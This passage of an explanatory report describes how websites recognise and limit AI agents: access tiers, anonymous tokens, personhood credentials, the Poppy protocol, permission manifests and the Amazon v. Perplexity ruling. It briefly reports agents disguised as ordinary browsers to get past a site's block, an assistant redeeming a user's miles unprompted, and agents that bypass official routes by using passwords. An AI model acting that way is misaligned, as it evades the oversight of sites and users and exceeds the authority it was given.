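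| Tier | What the hotel can recognise | What it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent, but none of its users | Reading room prices |
| Session | One run of the agent | Choosing dates and holding a room for ten minutes |
| Account | The same user on later visits | Reserving a room without paying in advance |
| Unique | The same person, whatever account they use | A discount limited to one per person |

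With a session identifier, the hotel can end the visit that is holding twenty rooms without affecting Muse's other users. The same user could then start another session, so the hotel might want an account identifier before it accepts reservations without payment. The operator or a third party supplies this identifier and keeps it the same across visits. It also helps honest guests, because the hotel can recognise a regular whose agent would otherwise look like any other.

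An account identifier is only as reliable as the checks on new accounts. If one person can open ten Muse accounts with ten email addresses, the hotel will see ten guests. The unique tier prevents this by requiring something that is hard to get twice, such as a government identity document or a World ID. That is excessive for an ordinary booking, since the hotel can take a card number and will meet the guest at the desk. It makes more sense for concert tickets, where one tout with a hundred accounts can spoil the sale for other buyers.

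The identifiers would also let sites hold operators accountable. The hotel could report an abusive user to Meta, which would have to act on the report, much as email providers act on reports of spam. Cloudflare intends to require evidence of such controls before it verifies an operator. This seems fair, because Meta, unlike the hotel, can close the user's account.

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), a more ambitious proposal by Chan and colleagues, would give each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information that others could look up. This might include the system's safety certificates, its incident record and whom to contact to shut it down. Chan and colleagues compared this to aviation, where an investigator may need to know about one particular Boeing 747 as well as about 747s in general. They thought such IDs most worthwhile for systems that make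 payments or contact real people, both of which the traveller's agent does.

The session tier works at the same level of detail, but it gives the hotel much less information. The hotel could see that the same run of Muse had made two requests, but not whether anyone had tested that version of Muse or whether it had botched other bookings. A hotel would probably never read such a record, but a bank or an accident investigator might.

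No tier proves that the traveller agreed to a particular booking. If the agent misreads May as March, the hotel will receive the wrong dates with a valid account identifier. Some companies are working on separate proof of consent. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes x401, a system in which a website can ask for a person's approval before it accepts an agent's action. The agent shows its user the terms, the user approves them with a biometric check, and a key protected by the user's hardware signs the result. This would settle most disputes about who ordered what. Each approval would also interrupt the traveller, so the system is better suited to booking a non-refundable suite than to asking about parking.

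### Proving good behaviour without a name

Session and account identifiers let a site link some of a user's visits. If the hotel only wants to limit how many searches each user makes, it can use cryptography to do so without linking any visits. Privacy Pass, an IETF standard, gives each user a limited supply of digital tokens, and the user's software sends a new one with each request. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how this could work for agents. Meta would act as the attester, confirming that the user has an account and has not exceeded an allowance of, say, 100 tokens an hour. An issuer would then sign the tokens, and the hotel would accept any validly signed token it had not seen before.

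If the issuer could read the tokens as it signed them, it could later compare records with the hotel and work out who had looked at which rooms. Privacy Pass prevents this with a blind signature. In a simplified version, the issuer publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by *n*. The three numbers are chosen so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives the original number back.

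- The agent picks a random token *k* and a random disguise *r*, and sends the issuer *k* × *r*^*e*.
- The issuer raises this to the power *d* and returns the result, which equals *k*^*d* × *r*.
- The agent divides by *r*, which leaves the signature *k*^*d*.
- The hotel raises the signature to the power *e* and checks that it gets *k*.

Suppose that *n* is 33, *e* is 3 and *d* is 7, and that the agent picks 5 as its token and 2 as its disguise. It sends 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7 after division by 33. The issuer returns 7⁷, which leaves 28, and the agent halves this to get 14. The hotel computes 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the hotel only 5 and 14. Since the agent chose the disguise at random, nothing connects the two pairs. (Real systems use numbers more than 600 digits long and process the token further before signing it.)

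The method works at scale, with Cloudflare handling billions of these tokens a day, mainly for services that hide their users' IP addresses. But the tokens have drawbacks for agents. Each one adds about half a kilobyte of traffic, so a thousand requests add 500 kilobytes. The hotel also can't cancel tokens it has already issued. If a user with 100 tokens starts to attack the site after using two, the hotel can refuse individual requests but can't cancel the other 98 tokens.

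Two newer designs deal with some of this. With an Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential, the agent contacts the issuer once and can then make up to a fixed number of visits to each site, including several at once, and no site can link them. With Anonymous Credit Tokens, the agent has a running balance of credits with the site. It might arrive at the hotel with 20 credits, and after each search the hotel would return a new credential worth one less. The hotel could deduct more credits for a heavy request, or return no credential to a visitor that misbehaved. An unusual balance might identify a visitor, so the agent supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the balance is above zero without revealing it.

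Both designs currently require the site and the issuer to hold the same secret key, so in practice a credential from Cloudflare would work only on websites that use Cloudflare. Versions whose credentials any site could check are possible but require more computation.

Privacy Pass tokens don't hide an IP address, a cookie or the time of a visit, and the hotel will learn the traveller's name when the agent books. With a cloud agent, the tokens protect the user from the website but not from the agent's operator. Meta, for example, runs the browser in which Muse works and can see every page it opens.

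### Decentralised, anonymous, accountable

Cloudflare thinks that a system for controlling access to websites can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but can have at most two of these properties. The web is mostly decentralised and anonymous, so a blocked visitor can come back as somebody new. Logging in with an account from another service makes visitors accountable and lets sites choose which services to accept, but it shows that service which sites a person uses. Combining anonymity with accountability probably requires an authority to make and enforce rules, and no widely used system combines the two for visitors to websites. The closest example is the system for websites' security certificates, in which the companies that issue certificates must follow common rules and face consequences if they break them.

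Credit tokens let the hotel stop renewing an abuser's credits without learning a name, but they don't escape the trilemma. The penalty works only if the abuser can't simply collect more credits elsewhere, so somebody has to ration them. With thousands of issuers, some will be careless, but limiting the number to a few makes those few powerful. Anonymity also makes it harder for new issuers to establish themselves, because the hotel has no way to report that an issuer's tokens tend to come from troublemakers.

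Cloudflare says the open web can't give up decentralisation, and admits that nobody fully knows how to build a decentralised system that also has the other two properties. The trilemma is a rule of thumb rather than a theorem. A hotel also doesn't need a perfect solution, because slowing down a few people who want to reserve twenty rooms is much easier than stopping a determined criminal.

### Proving that there is one person

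The strictest way to ration something is to allow one per person. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes a digital credential for this, which would let people prove to a website that they are real without revealing who they are. Its two essential features are that an issuer gives each person only one credential and that the person appears under a different pseudonym at each site, so that even the sites and the issuer working together can't track them. A hotel could therefore see that a guest had already used a discount, but it couldn't find out what the same person had bought from an airline.

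World ID is the best-known attempt to build something similar. In its most secure form, a device called the Orb scans a person's iris and turns the scan into an encrypted code. Biometric Update reports that World ID has more than 40 million users, of whom nearly 20 million have verified themselves in person. Tiago Sada, the chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, argues that scanning people in person is necessary because AI can fake any signal that originates digitally. He says attackers have sometimes defeated new checks for a live face within a year. His company has a commercial interest in this argument, but it seems broadly right. However, it applies only to sign-up, and an iris scan doesn't stop a person from renting out the resulting credential later.

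In March 2026, Tools for Humanity released a trial version of AgentKit, software that lets people lend their World ID to an agent. According to U.Today's *World Launches AgentKit Beta to Bring Human Identity Verification to AI Agents*, one person can lend the credential to several agents, and a website can tell that the same person is behind all of them. Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility* relays the company's example of the problem this addresses. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, a few people used large numbers of agents to promote particular crypto tokens. Counting the people behind the agents would have shown how few were involved.

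When a person uses a World ID directly, the site learns that a human is probably there, but when an agent uses a borrowed one, the site learns only that some human is behind the agent, and that person may not be watching. The hotel can still use a borrowed proof to limit discounts. But the proof doesn't show an advertiser that anybody saw an advertisement, or show the receptionist that a person wrote the email about the late arrival.

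Sada compared the arrangement to giving someone power of attorney, according to The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity launches AgentKit for AI agents*. A power of attorney names the person who grants it and the person who receives it, and sets out what the second may do for the first. A World ID lent to an agent provides less, because it is anonymous by design and contains no instructions. If the agent causes serious harm, the site can bar the ID's holder but can't learn from the ID whom to sue.

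People may also hesitate to let software use their identity. Biometric Update cites a survey by the identity company Signicat in which only 15% of 4,050 European consumers said they would trust AI to use their digital identity. In the same research, 95% of financial providers planned to support applications started by authorised agents.

### Gatekeepers and compulsory proofs

Anyone with a domain name can use Web Bot Auth without permission. If a student publishes a key, the hotel can check the student's signatures without any earlier contact. The hotel must then decide whether to admit a stranger with a valid signature, and a small business will probably leave that decision to a company such as Cloudflare. In *The age of agents*, Lee announced Cloudflare's "signed agents" category in August 2025, with ChatGPT's agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as its first members. Operators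 have to apply and comply with Cloudflare's policy.

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* adds that applicants need a minimum amount of traffic and are dropped from the list if their traffic dies down. The article calls this both quality control for Cloudflare's customers and gatekeeping for the web, and both descriptions seem accurate. An agent built for a few hundred blind users might behave perfectly and still never generate enough traffic to qualify.

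The IETF's *DRAFT Charter* for the Web Bot Auth working group said that the group's design should not create new "choke points" around the identity of software other than browsers. The technology meets this condition, since anyone can sign and anyone can check a signature, but the lists of trusted agents do not. Several competing lists, published by consumer groups or hotel associations as well as by security companies, would remedy this by preventing one company's rejection from shutting an agent out of a large part of the web. Meunier and Major's draft allows for such lists, because a list needs to contain only the addresses of key directories.

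Optional proofs may also become compulsory. Cloudflare warns that this could easily happen with its own work. A token that now shows that a visitor solved a CAPTCHA could later show that the visitor owns an approved phone. Cloudflare answers that sites already demand a great deal, by blocking VPNs or requiring an account, and that users can at least see and refuse an explicit request. But someone booking a hotel in Lisbon can't realistically refuse if every hotel there makes the same request.

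Advice to site owners already differs on how to treat unsigned requests. Meunier and Major say that their draft gives sites no grounds for treating them differently. Loosemore's flowchart for handling agents begins by checking the operator's signature, with the words "No signature, no entry". Loosemore has important transactions in mind, such as appealing against an official decision, where caution makes sense. But the rule can only stop agents that identify themselves as agents. An unsigned agent in an ordinary browser would pass as the customer, so Loosemore also recommends limits on the action itself, including spending caps and a way to undo mistakes. Those limits would protect the service even if it accepted unsigned agents.

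### Exclusion and tracking

Any proof a site demands will exclude some people. Cloudflare notes that issuing tokens only to devices whose maker can vouch for them would exclude people with older devices, and requiring an Apple or Google account would exclude people who use neither. World ID's highest level requires a visit to an Orb, and many people don't have a suitable identity document. Today's guesswork also excludes people, since phone users find CAPTCHAs especially difficult. A site could reduce the harm by accepting several kinds of proof and by asking for the unique tier only when it needs to count people. The hotel should also keep a telephone number.

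Tracking is the most serious objection to the unique tier. Biometric Update describes the tier's identifier as persisting everywhere and notes that using it across services raises privacy questions. If the hotel, an airline and a pharmacy all received the same identifier, they could combine their records of one person even if none of them knew the person's name. A pseudonym doesn't prevent this if it stays the same. According to Fortune (2026), Cloudflare's own identity service, launched in August 2026, gives users a permanent web address that they can assign to their agents, and lets them remain pseudonymous. If a traveller used that address at every site, it could easily be used to track them.

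Two cryptographic schemes let sites limit abuse without being able to combine their records. Adler and colleagues' credential gives each site a different pseudonym, and Privacy Pass gives the site no lasting identifier at all. However, sites often profit from knowing more, and they choose which of the four tiers to ask for. A rule that sites should ask for the lowest tier that deals with the risk would help, but Trusted Agent Delegation has no obvious way to enforce one.

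### What is in use

Cloudflare says that by April 2026, OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud division and Cloudflare itself were all signing requests from their platforms. Their agents don't necessarily all identify themselves, since OpenAI had still not named the browser behind Dots in October. Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents has passed 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week, according to Biometric Update. Payment companies have also adopted the method. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* describes a scheme with Visa and Mastercard in which shops check an agent's signature and the card network can link the purchase to a cardholder. This may be the most practical answer for the hotel, which already relies on card companies to vouch for strangers.

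The standard is behind schedule. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* (2025) page shows that the working group started in October 2025 and planned to submit its authentication method for approval by April 2026. It adopted Meunier and Major's text as a working draft only on 1 September. The draft defines no way to revoke a stolen key. An operator can remove the key from its directory, but each site keeps accepting it until the site's saved copy expires.

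Trusted Agent Delegation is at a much earlier stage. Its backers have set up a coalition to take specific problems to the IETF, but they have given no timetable and, as Rijo points out, have not named its members. Cloudflare's customers can already try one part of the idea, a tool in early access that shows a site whether a personal agent made a particular login or sign-up request. The tool also lets the site use a scrambled identifier to block that account without blocking the agent's other users.

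Governments are further behind on proving whom an agent represents. At a webinar on 11 November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank rated how well public services could use existing digital infrastructure to answer the questions they should ask. Eichholtzer rated national identity systems as strong at confirming who had approved an action, but only partly able to show for whom an agent was acting. They were weak at proving that somebody has the authority to represent a company, which would matter if the traveller's employer were paying for the room. According to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, Eichholtzer said the means of confirming that a particular action falls within an agent's authority were still "to be built".

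## What can a site allow a recognised agent to do?

After checking an agent's signature, a hotel still has to decide what the agent may do. Many companies have chosen one of two extremes: they block agents, as Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026, or they let an agent sign in with the customer's password and do whatever the customer could do. Airlines are divided, according to Biometric Update's *Indicio*. On 11 November, United said it would block unauthorised agents after seeing unintended purchases and misuse of frequent flyer accounts. Delta lets agents book through customers' accounts but holds the customers responsible for supervising them.

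The Personal Agent Protocol, known as Poppy, is an open standard for the options between blocking every agent and letting agents act as the user with full access. Meta leads it with Sierra, a company that makes customer-service AI. In the example on the project's website, a hotel could let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the user has signed in, and accept a booking only with the user's approval.

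### One booking through Poppy

Sierra and Meta announced Poppy on 6 October 2026, published a first draft three days later and released version 1.0 on 13 November, according to the list of posts on Sierra's *Bret Taylor* page.

The hotel starts by publishing a file called `poppy.json` at a fixed address on its website. The file identifies the company and lists the kinds of access an agent can request, which engineers call scopes. It also shows where to find any APIs or customer-service agent that the company offers. Park (2026), in *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*, reproduces an example for a shop from the 1.0 specification. Part of the hotel's file might look like this:

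```json
{
  "protocol_version": "1.0",
  "organization": { "name": "Example Hotel", "domain": "hotel.example" },
  "auth": {
    "scopes": {
      "bookings:read": "See your reservations",
      "bookings:write": "Make, change or cancel a reservation"
    },
    "scope_hints": {
      "bookings:read": { "changes": "none", "personal_data": true },
      "bookings:write": { "changes": "irreversible", "personal_data": true }
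    }
  }
}
```

The word "irreversible" marks access that could lead to a change nobody can undo. *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), from the independent tracker poppy.md, noted that customers could choose only between read-only and write access in the October draft. Companies can now name their own scopes, so the hotel could separate permission to book a room from permission to cancel one.

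The traveller's agent reads the file and opens a guest session, which is enough to look for a double room in May. It identifies itself to the hotel, but its operator doesn't have to register beforehand. Eric Charles, a software developer, built working versions of both sides from the October draft. Charles (2026) explains in *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* that almost every request includes fresh proof that the agent holds the right cryptographic key, so a thief who copied its session token couldn't use it. The traveller also has a different identifier at each company, which makes tracking harder.

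If the agent needs the traveller's account, for instance to use loyalty points, the traveller signs in on the hotel's own page and chooses what access to grant. The agent receives a token limited to that access and never handles the password. The hotel can then let the traveller's agent use an API, talk to the hotel's own agent or browse the ordinary website in the same session.

Poppy therefore lets an agent identify itself and accept limits without a separate interface. When the agent opens a web page, its browser proves which session it belongs to, and the hotel applies the traveller's permissions to that page. Adding these checks to an old website would take a lot of work. If the hotel's programmers forgot to add one to the cancellation page, an agent with read-only access could cancel the booking.

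In Poppy conversations, both sides have to indicate whether a person or an AI is speaking. A receptionist who took over from the hotel's chatbot would therefore know that the traveller's agent was writing. Someone who emailed the hotel outside Poppy would not have to disclose this.

Access lasts until the traveller or the hotel revokes it. Because the hotel records the agent separately from the traveller, it can cut off the agent without signing the traveller out. But revoking access doesn't undo a booking, so the hotel also needs a way to get approval before the agent books.

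### Who asks for approval?

An extension to the October draft sets out how approval works. The hotel proposes one exact action, such as booking a double room for two nights from 14 May at €260. The traveller approves that version of the proposal, and the hotel carries it out at most once. If the price changes, the hotel has to make a new proposal. A traveller who read the dates before approving would notice that the agent had confused May with March.

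However, Park points out that signed approvals and payments tied to an approval are still on the roadmap after version 1.0. The standard doesn't yet give the hotel a signature it could produce in a dispute. Proof's x401 system, launched in October, already provides one. According to the company's announcement in PYMNTS's *Proof launches x401 so AI agents can prove who they represent*, the signature becomes invalid if the agent changes the amount or the recipient after the user has signed.

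An agent's operator can also have the agent ask its user for approval. Meta's Muse checks with its user before it spends money or sends an email, according to PPC Land's *meta puts an ai agent that buys things inside whatsapp us only*. This protects the traveller from some of Muse's mistakes, but the hotel can't see whether Muse asked, so it has to rely on Meta unless it sends its own request to the traveller's phone.

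A site can let a recognised agent hold an offer until the customer is available to approve it. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) describes a product that supports this. An agent that finds a flight overnight can hold the fare and send the airline, times and total price to the customer's phone for approval in the morning. This works only if the seller is willing to hold the offer, and a hotel with one room left might not be.

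Frequent requests for approval are also a problem. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads digital identity work at the US standards agency NIST, warned of "consent exhaustion", according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Someone who has to approve twenty actions a day will probably stop reading the requests. The extension to Poppy therefore also allows standing permissions with limits on each term. The traveller might let the agent book any double room in Lisbon under €150 a night for those two nights. The hotel would still do well to ask again before selling a non-refundable room.

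### When the agent uses the traveller's password

Poppy's October draft also lets an agent sign in with the user's own email address and password, if the company permits it. This looks very much like the practice Poppy is trying to replace.

Help Net Security uses "impersonation" for the old practice in which an agent types the customer's password and one-time code into the ordinary login page, and the company's records show only a customer signing in. Under delegation, the customer grants the agent limited authority, and the records distinguish the agent from the customer.

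Biometric Update's article on the airlines gives a hypothetical example of why the difference matters. Sarah gives her household's AI assistant the login for her frequent flyer account so it can watch fares. One night the assistant redeems 120,000 of her miles. The airline knows only that the miles are gone, not whether her husband asked the assistant about a flight or somebody hijacked the account.

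Read-only access would have prevented this, and it was all the assistant needed to watch fares. If Sarah had granted write access, the airline would know that the assistant had redeemed the miles, but not whether Sarah or her husband had told it to, because they share the assistant.

Under Poppy, an agent that uses a password has already identified itself. The hotel can record that Muse signed in for the traveller, which makes this delegation, at least in the hotel's records. The hotel can also allow less access than it would after a sign-in on its own page.

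But an agent that holds the password could leave the Poppy session, log in through the ordinary page and do everything the traveller can do. Revoking the agent's token wouldn't prevent this, so the traveller would also have to change the password. The password is also poor evidence of consent, because it suggests that the traveller once trusted the agent with the account, but not that they agreed to let it cancel a booking.

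Charles designed the software so that the password never reaches the AI model. This makes a leak less likely, but the operator's software still handles the password, and the traveller has to trust the operator not to use it elsewhere.

Password managers offer similar protection on sites that don't use Poppy. 1Password for Agents shows the user which login an agent is requesting and why, then fills in the form without revealing the password to the agent. *1Password Now Has A Tool For Logging Agents Into Your Accounts* points out that the agent can still act within the account once it is signed in. In 1Password's version for Anthropic's Claude, access ends when the task does, according to Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay*. That limits how long the agent can use the account, but not what it can do there. The hotel may also be unable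 to tell that an agent, rather than the customer, is signing in.

The hotel has little reason to accept passwords from agents for anything beyond reading. When the traveller signs in on the hotel's own page, the agent also gets lasting access, so the traveller would only need to sign in once.

### A simpler way to state the rules

A small hotel may not have anyone who can build sessions, tokens and permission checks. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose something much simpler, a file called `agent-permissions.json` that works rather like robots.txt. Where robots.txt covers which pages a program may fetch, this file covers what an agent may do on them. The hotel's file might contain these rules:

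```json
[
  { "verb": "follow_link", "selector": "*", "allowed": true },
  { "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#book-now", "allowed": true,
    "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } },
  { "verb": "click_element", "selector": ".no-agent", "allowed": false }
]
```

An agent may follow any link, but it needs a person's approval before it clicks "Book now", and it must not click anything that the hotel has marked "no-agent". The hotel can also set a rate limit, such as ten posts an hour, or publish different rules for a particular page. If the hotel has an API that agents should use instead, the file can point to it.

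Some rules are hard to attach to a button, so the file can also contain instructions in ordinary English. In one of Marro and colleagues' examples, agents must add "_bot" to their username when they create an account. If agents obeyed this on a review site, future guests would see that software had posted a review. Another example forbids agents from sending direct messages to any user except the site's administrators.

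An agent can break any of these rules. Marro and colleagues accept this, and argue that robots.txt has worked reasonably well with the big search engines because their interests were close enough to those of websites, while data scrapers often ignore it because they want as much data as they can get.

Operators of personal agents have mixed incentives to follow a site's rules. Meta doesn't want Muse to book the wrong room, so it would probably follow a hotel's rule that requires approval before payment. It would have much less reason to follow a rule against comparing the hotel's prices with a competitor's, since its users want to compare prices.

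| | Poppy | Permission manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits? | The hotel, and the traveller within them | The hotel |
| Does the hotel learn which agent is visiting? | Yes | Not from the manifest |
| What stops a forbidden action? | The hotel's server refuses it | The agent's willingness to obey |
| What must the hotel build? | Sessions, sign-in and permission checks | One file |

The hotel can enforce parts of a manifest by other means. Its server can count requests, and it can refuse an action once it has identified the visitor as an agent. But it can't tell whether a person approved a click. Marro and colleagues want sites to focus on blocking agents that break the rules instead of blocking all agents, but a site would first have to detect which agents are breaking them.

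The two systems could work together. A manifest would suit the hotel's public pages, where little can go wrong, while Poppy could protect reservations and loyalty accounts. Marro and colleagues don't expect every site to want a manifest, and mention that sites that depend on advertising may prefer to keep agents out.

### Who uses Poppy?

Poppy has signed up partners quickly. Its early partners included Walmart, Shopify and Stripe, according to The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*. *Il tuo agente AI farà shopping al posto tuo. Ma ti fidi?* (2026), on the Italian blog melamorsicata.it, noted that Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Apple were absent from the launch. OpenAI joined three days later as a design partner, along with Visa and 33 others, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents*. Poppy had more than 100 design partners by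 the release of version 1.0, though a company can be one without accepting agents on its own site.

Sierra said in November that every Shopify shop now publishes a Poppy file automatically, and that Muse checks for one on every site it visits. Shopify's decision probably matters more than the number of partners, because most shop owners would never have written such a file.

But when Park checked the files of three Shopify shops on 17 November, all three followed version 0.4, and so did the file of Mercury, a financial company that Sierra listed as a live partner. Versions 0.4 and 1.0 are incompatible, so an agent that supported only version 1.0 couldn't use any of the four. The problem may be short-lived, since the standard is only weeks old, but the number of published files overstated how many sites a 1.0 agent could use.

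The live services are fairly cautious. Mercury's customers can have an agent check balances and request transfers, but Mercury sends the money only after the request passes the account's approval rules. Turkish Airlines lets an agent look up fares or find a booking from its reference number and the passenger's surname. The agent can also search for business-class upgrades for members of the airline's loyalty scheme, who approve the purchase before paying. Sierra named Synchrony, a lender, as a third live partner, but also described it as still exploring what agents could do.

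Other standards overlap with Poppy. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) explains that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol establishes which agent is visiting, while Poppy deals with who sent it and what it may do. PACT, from the companies Decagon and Instinct, came out on the same day as Poppy and addresses the same question. Instinct was already a Poppy partner, and PACT's backers have since offered it as material for Poppy's working group. A hotel that waits a few months may therefore have fewer standards to choose from.

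### Who gains control?

Poppy lets the traveller allow an agent to see a reservation without allowing it to cancel one, which password sharing does not. melamorsicata.it objects that the user must understand the difference between reading and writing, judge the risks and remember to revoke access later. That is a fair complaint about a long list of permissions, but a traveller who shares a password takes on the same risks without any of the controls. A hotel can also make the choice easier by starting with read-only access.

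The hotel gains more than the traveller does. It decides which agents to admit, how their users sign in and what scopes exist, and the traveller can only choose from what it offers. If one scope covers making, changing and cancelling reservations, a traveller can't let an agent make reservations without also letting it change and cancel them. Worse, the hotel could let agents book rooms but require people to phone to cancel. In the simulated car rental market described earlier, a rule like that kept most assisted customers from cancelling in time.

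Poppy also lets a company follow one customer's session across its website, APIs and conversations, which the project advertises as a way to understand customer behaviour. A hotel needs some of this information to answer a question about a booking, but a Poppy session could also show it every room the traveller's agent looked at before choosing one, which it doesn't need to know.

Operators lose some freedom, because an agent with a limited token can't do everything its user could, but companies are less likely to block its access. Meta has a particular advantage because it helps lead the standard and runs one of the most popular agents that use it. A little-known agent can also use Poppy, but a hotel may still refuse it.

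A law could correct part of this imbalance by requiring companies to let agents cancel anything they let agents buy. The standard could also define common scopes for such cases, so that a traveller doesn't have to study a new list at every hotel.

### Agents that don't use the official route

None of these limits apply to an agent that ignores `poppy.json` and signs in on the human page. If the hotel doesn't notice, that agent has full access to the account, while an agent that identifies itself and gets a read-only token can't change the dates. PYMNTS reports that only 23% of merchants can clearly identify AI-driven traffic, so most of them probably wouldn't notice.

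An operator might still choose Poppy because an API is faster than clicking through pages, and because a site that recognises the agent is less likely to interrupt it with a CAPTCHA. These advantages matter only if the official route lets the agent finish the task. If the hotel's API can search for rooms but not book them, the traveller has good reason to give the agent a password instead, which could leave the hotel with less control than if it had allowed bookings through the API.

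The hotel could also ask for confirmation by phone for the most sensitive actions, such as changing an account's email address or spending a large number of loyalty points, whether or not the visitor seems to be software. Guests without agents would face the extra step too, so the hotel should keep it for actions that are rare and hard to reverse.

Blocking all undeclared software would be a harsher response, and Poppy may make it more tempting, because the hotel can now say that agents have a proper way in. It would also shut out harmless agents whose developers haven't adopted the standard, along with some human guests. Before blocking anyone, the hotel should at least make sure the official route lets those visitors do what they came to do.

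## When an agent visits a site, who is the visitor in law?

Suppose the hotel has told Meta that it doesn't want Muse on its site, but the traveller has an account there and sends Muse to book a room through that account. If the law treats the visit as the traveller's, the hotel is dealing with a customer who uses unusual software. If the law treats it as Meta's, the company has accessed the hotel's computers after being told not to, which can be a crime in the United States.

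An American appeals court first considered this question in August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. It decided that the visitor was the user, but its reasoning may not apply to an agent like Muse.

### Two ways to describe the visit

Perplexity thinks an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. Amazon's customers may sign in, look at products and buy them, so on this view they may also have software do it for them. Amazon thinks an agent that shops in other companies' stores needs those companies' consent. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared such agents to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants, and said agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part.

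The comparison fits some agents better than others. A delivery app shows a restaurant's menu and takes the order itself, so customers may blame the restaurant for the app's mistakes. A browser that fills in a form on Amazon's own page does much less. But Amazon could make its point without delivery apps. A hotel can bar a guest's friend from the building even if the guest lent the friend a room key.

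The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, accepted a similar argument in 2016. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, it held that a website may revoke a company's access even if users have willingly given the company their login details. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that if the company continues after a formal demand to stop, it is accessing the site without authorisation.

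### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity's Comet is a browser with an optional AI agent, which the court called the Assistant. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes how it divides the work:

1. A customer asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page in the customer's browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers analyse the screenshot and send back instructions for navigating the page.
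4. The browser follows the instructions and sends any request to Amazon from the customer's own computer.

Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (2026) reports Amazon's claim that it and Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents, and that Perplexity later resumed it with an agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the store. Perplexity declined to send a User-Agent header identifying the Assistant. It had an obvious reason to refuse, since Amazon could have used the header to block the Assistant. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter and sued in November 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reports that Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying.

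Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. The CFAA dates from 1986 and carries criminal penalties, but companies can also sue under it. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out what Amazon had to prove, which was that Perplexity

- intentionally accessed a computer,
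- did so without authorisation, or went beyond its authorisation,
- obtained information by doing so,
- obtained it from a "protected" computer, and
- caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, focused on authorisation. On 9 March 2026, she found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as NDTV Profit's *Amazon Wins US Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* reports. She granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, requiring Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. The injunction never took effect because Chesney had delayed it for a week to allow an appeal, and the Ninth Circuit put it on hold on the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg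 Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### "A tool, not a person"

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. It thought that Amazon would probably fail to prove the first item on the list, that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and "whoever" means a person, which includes a company.
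2. To access a computer means to enter the computer system itself.
3. The Assistant can't be the one who did so because, however advanced it is, it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".
4. Perplexity is a company, so it could have done so, but its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.
5. The customer's computer did communicate with Amazon's servers, at the customer's direction. The customer therefore accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

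The third step is the most quotable, but it rules out only the Assistant, which Amazon had not sued. The fourth step helped Perplexity, and for it the court quoted the brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation and its allies, according to Search Engine Journal (2026). The court was interpreting the word "whoever" in one statute, so its remark doesn't settle whether the law could ever treat an agent as a person.

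The judges found that *Power Ventures* did not decide the case because the company's own systems there had caused messages to appear on Facebook, and the court had assumed that this was access before turning to authorisation. They found Comet closer to the browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, which collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension because it acts on the page, but neither company's servers had direct contact with the website's.

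The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges interpret an ambiguous criminal law narrowly. On Amazon's theory, people who used the Assistant might themselves be guilty of a crime. This argument is the most persuasive part of the opinion, because Congress is unlikely to have meant a law against hacking to cover someone who asks a browser to find washing powder.

The fourth step is easier to attack. Perplexity's servers work out how the Assistant should move through the store, so one could argue that Perplexity causes the visit even if it never contacts Amazon. This objection is stronger under the California law, which also covers someone who causes access, but the court reached the same result there. Perplexity's defenders might reply that a satnav's maker isn't driving the car, even though the satnav directs every turn. That is fair as long as the driver is watching the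 road, but Comet's user may have left the Assistant unattended.

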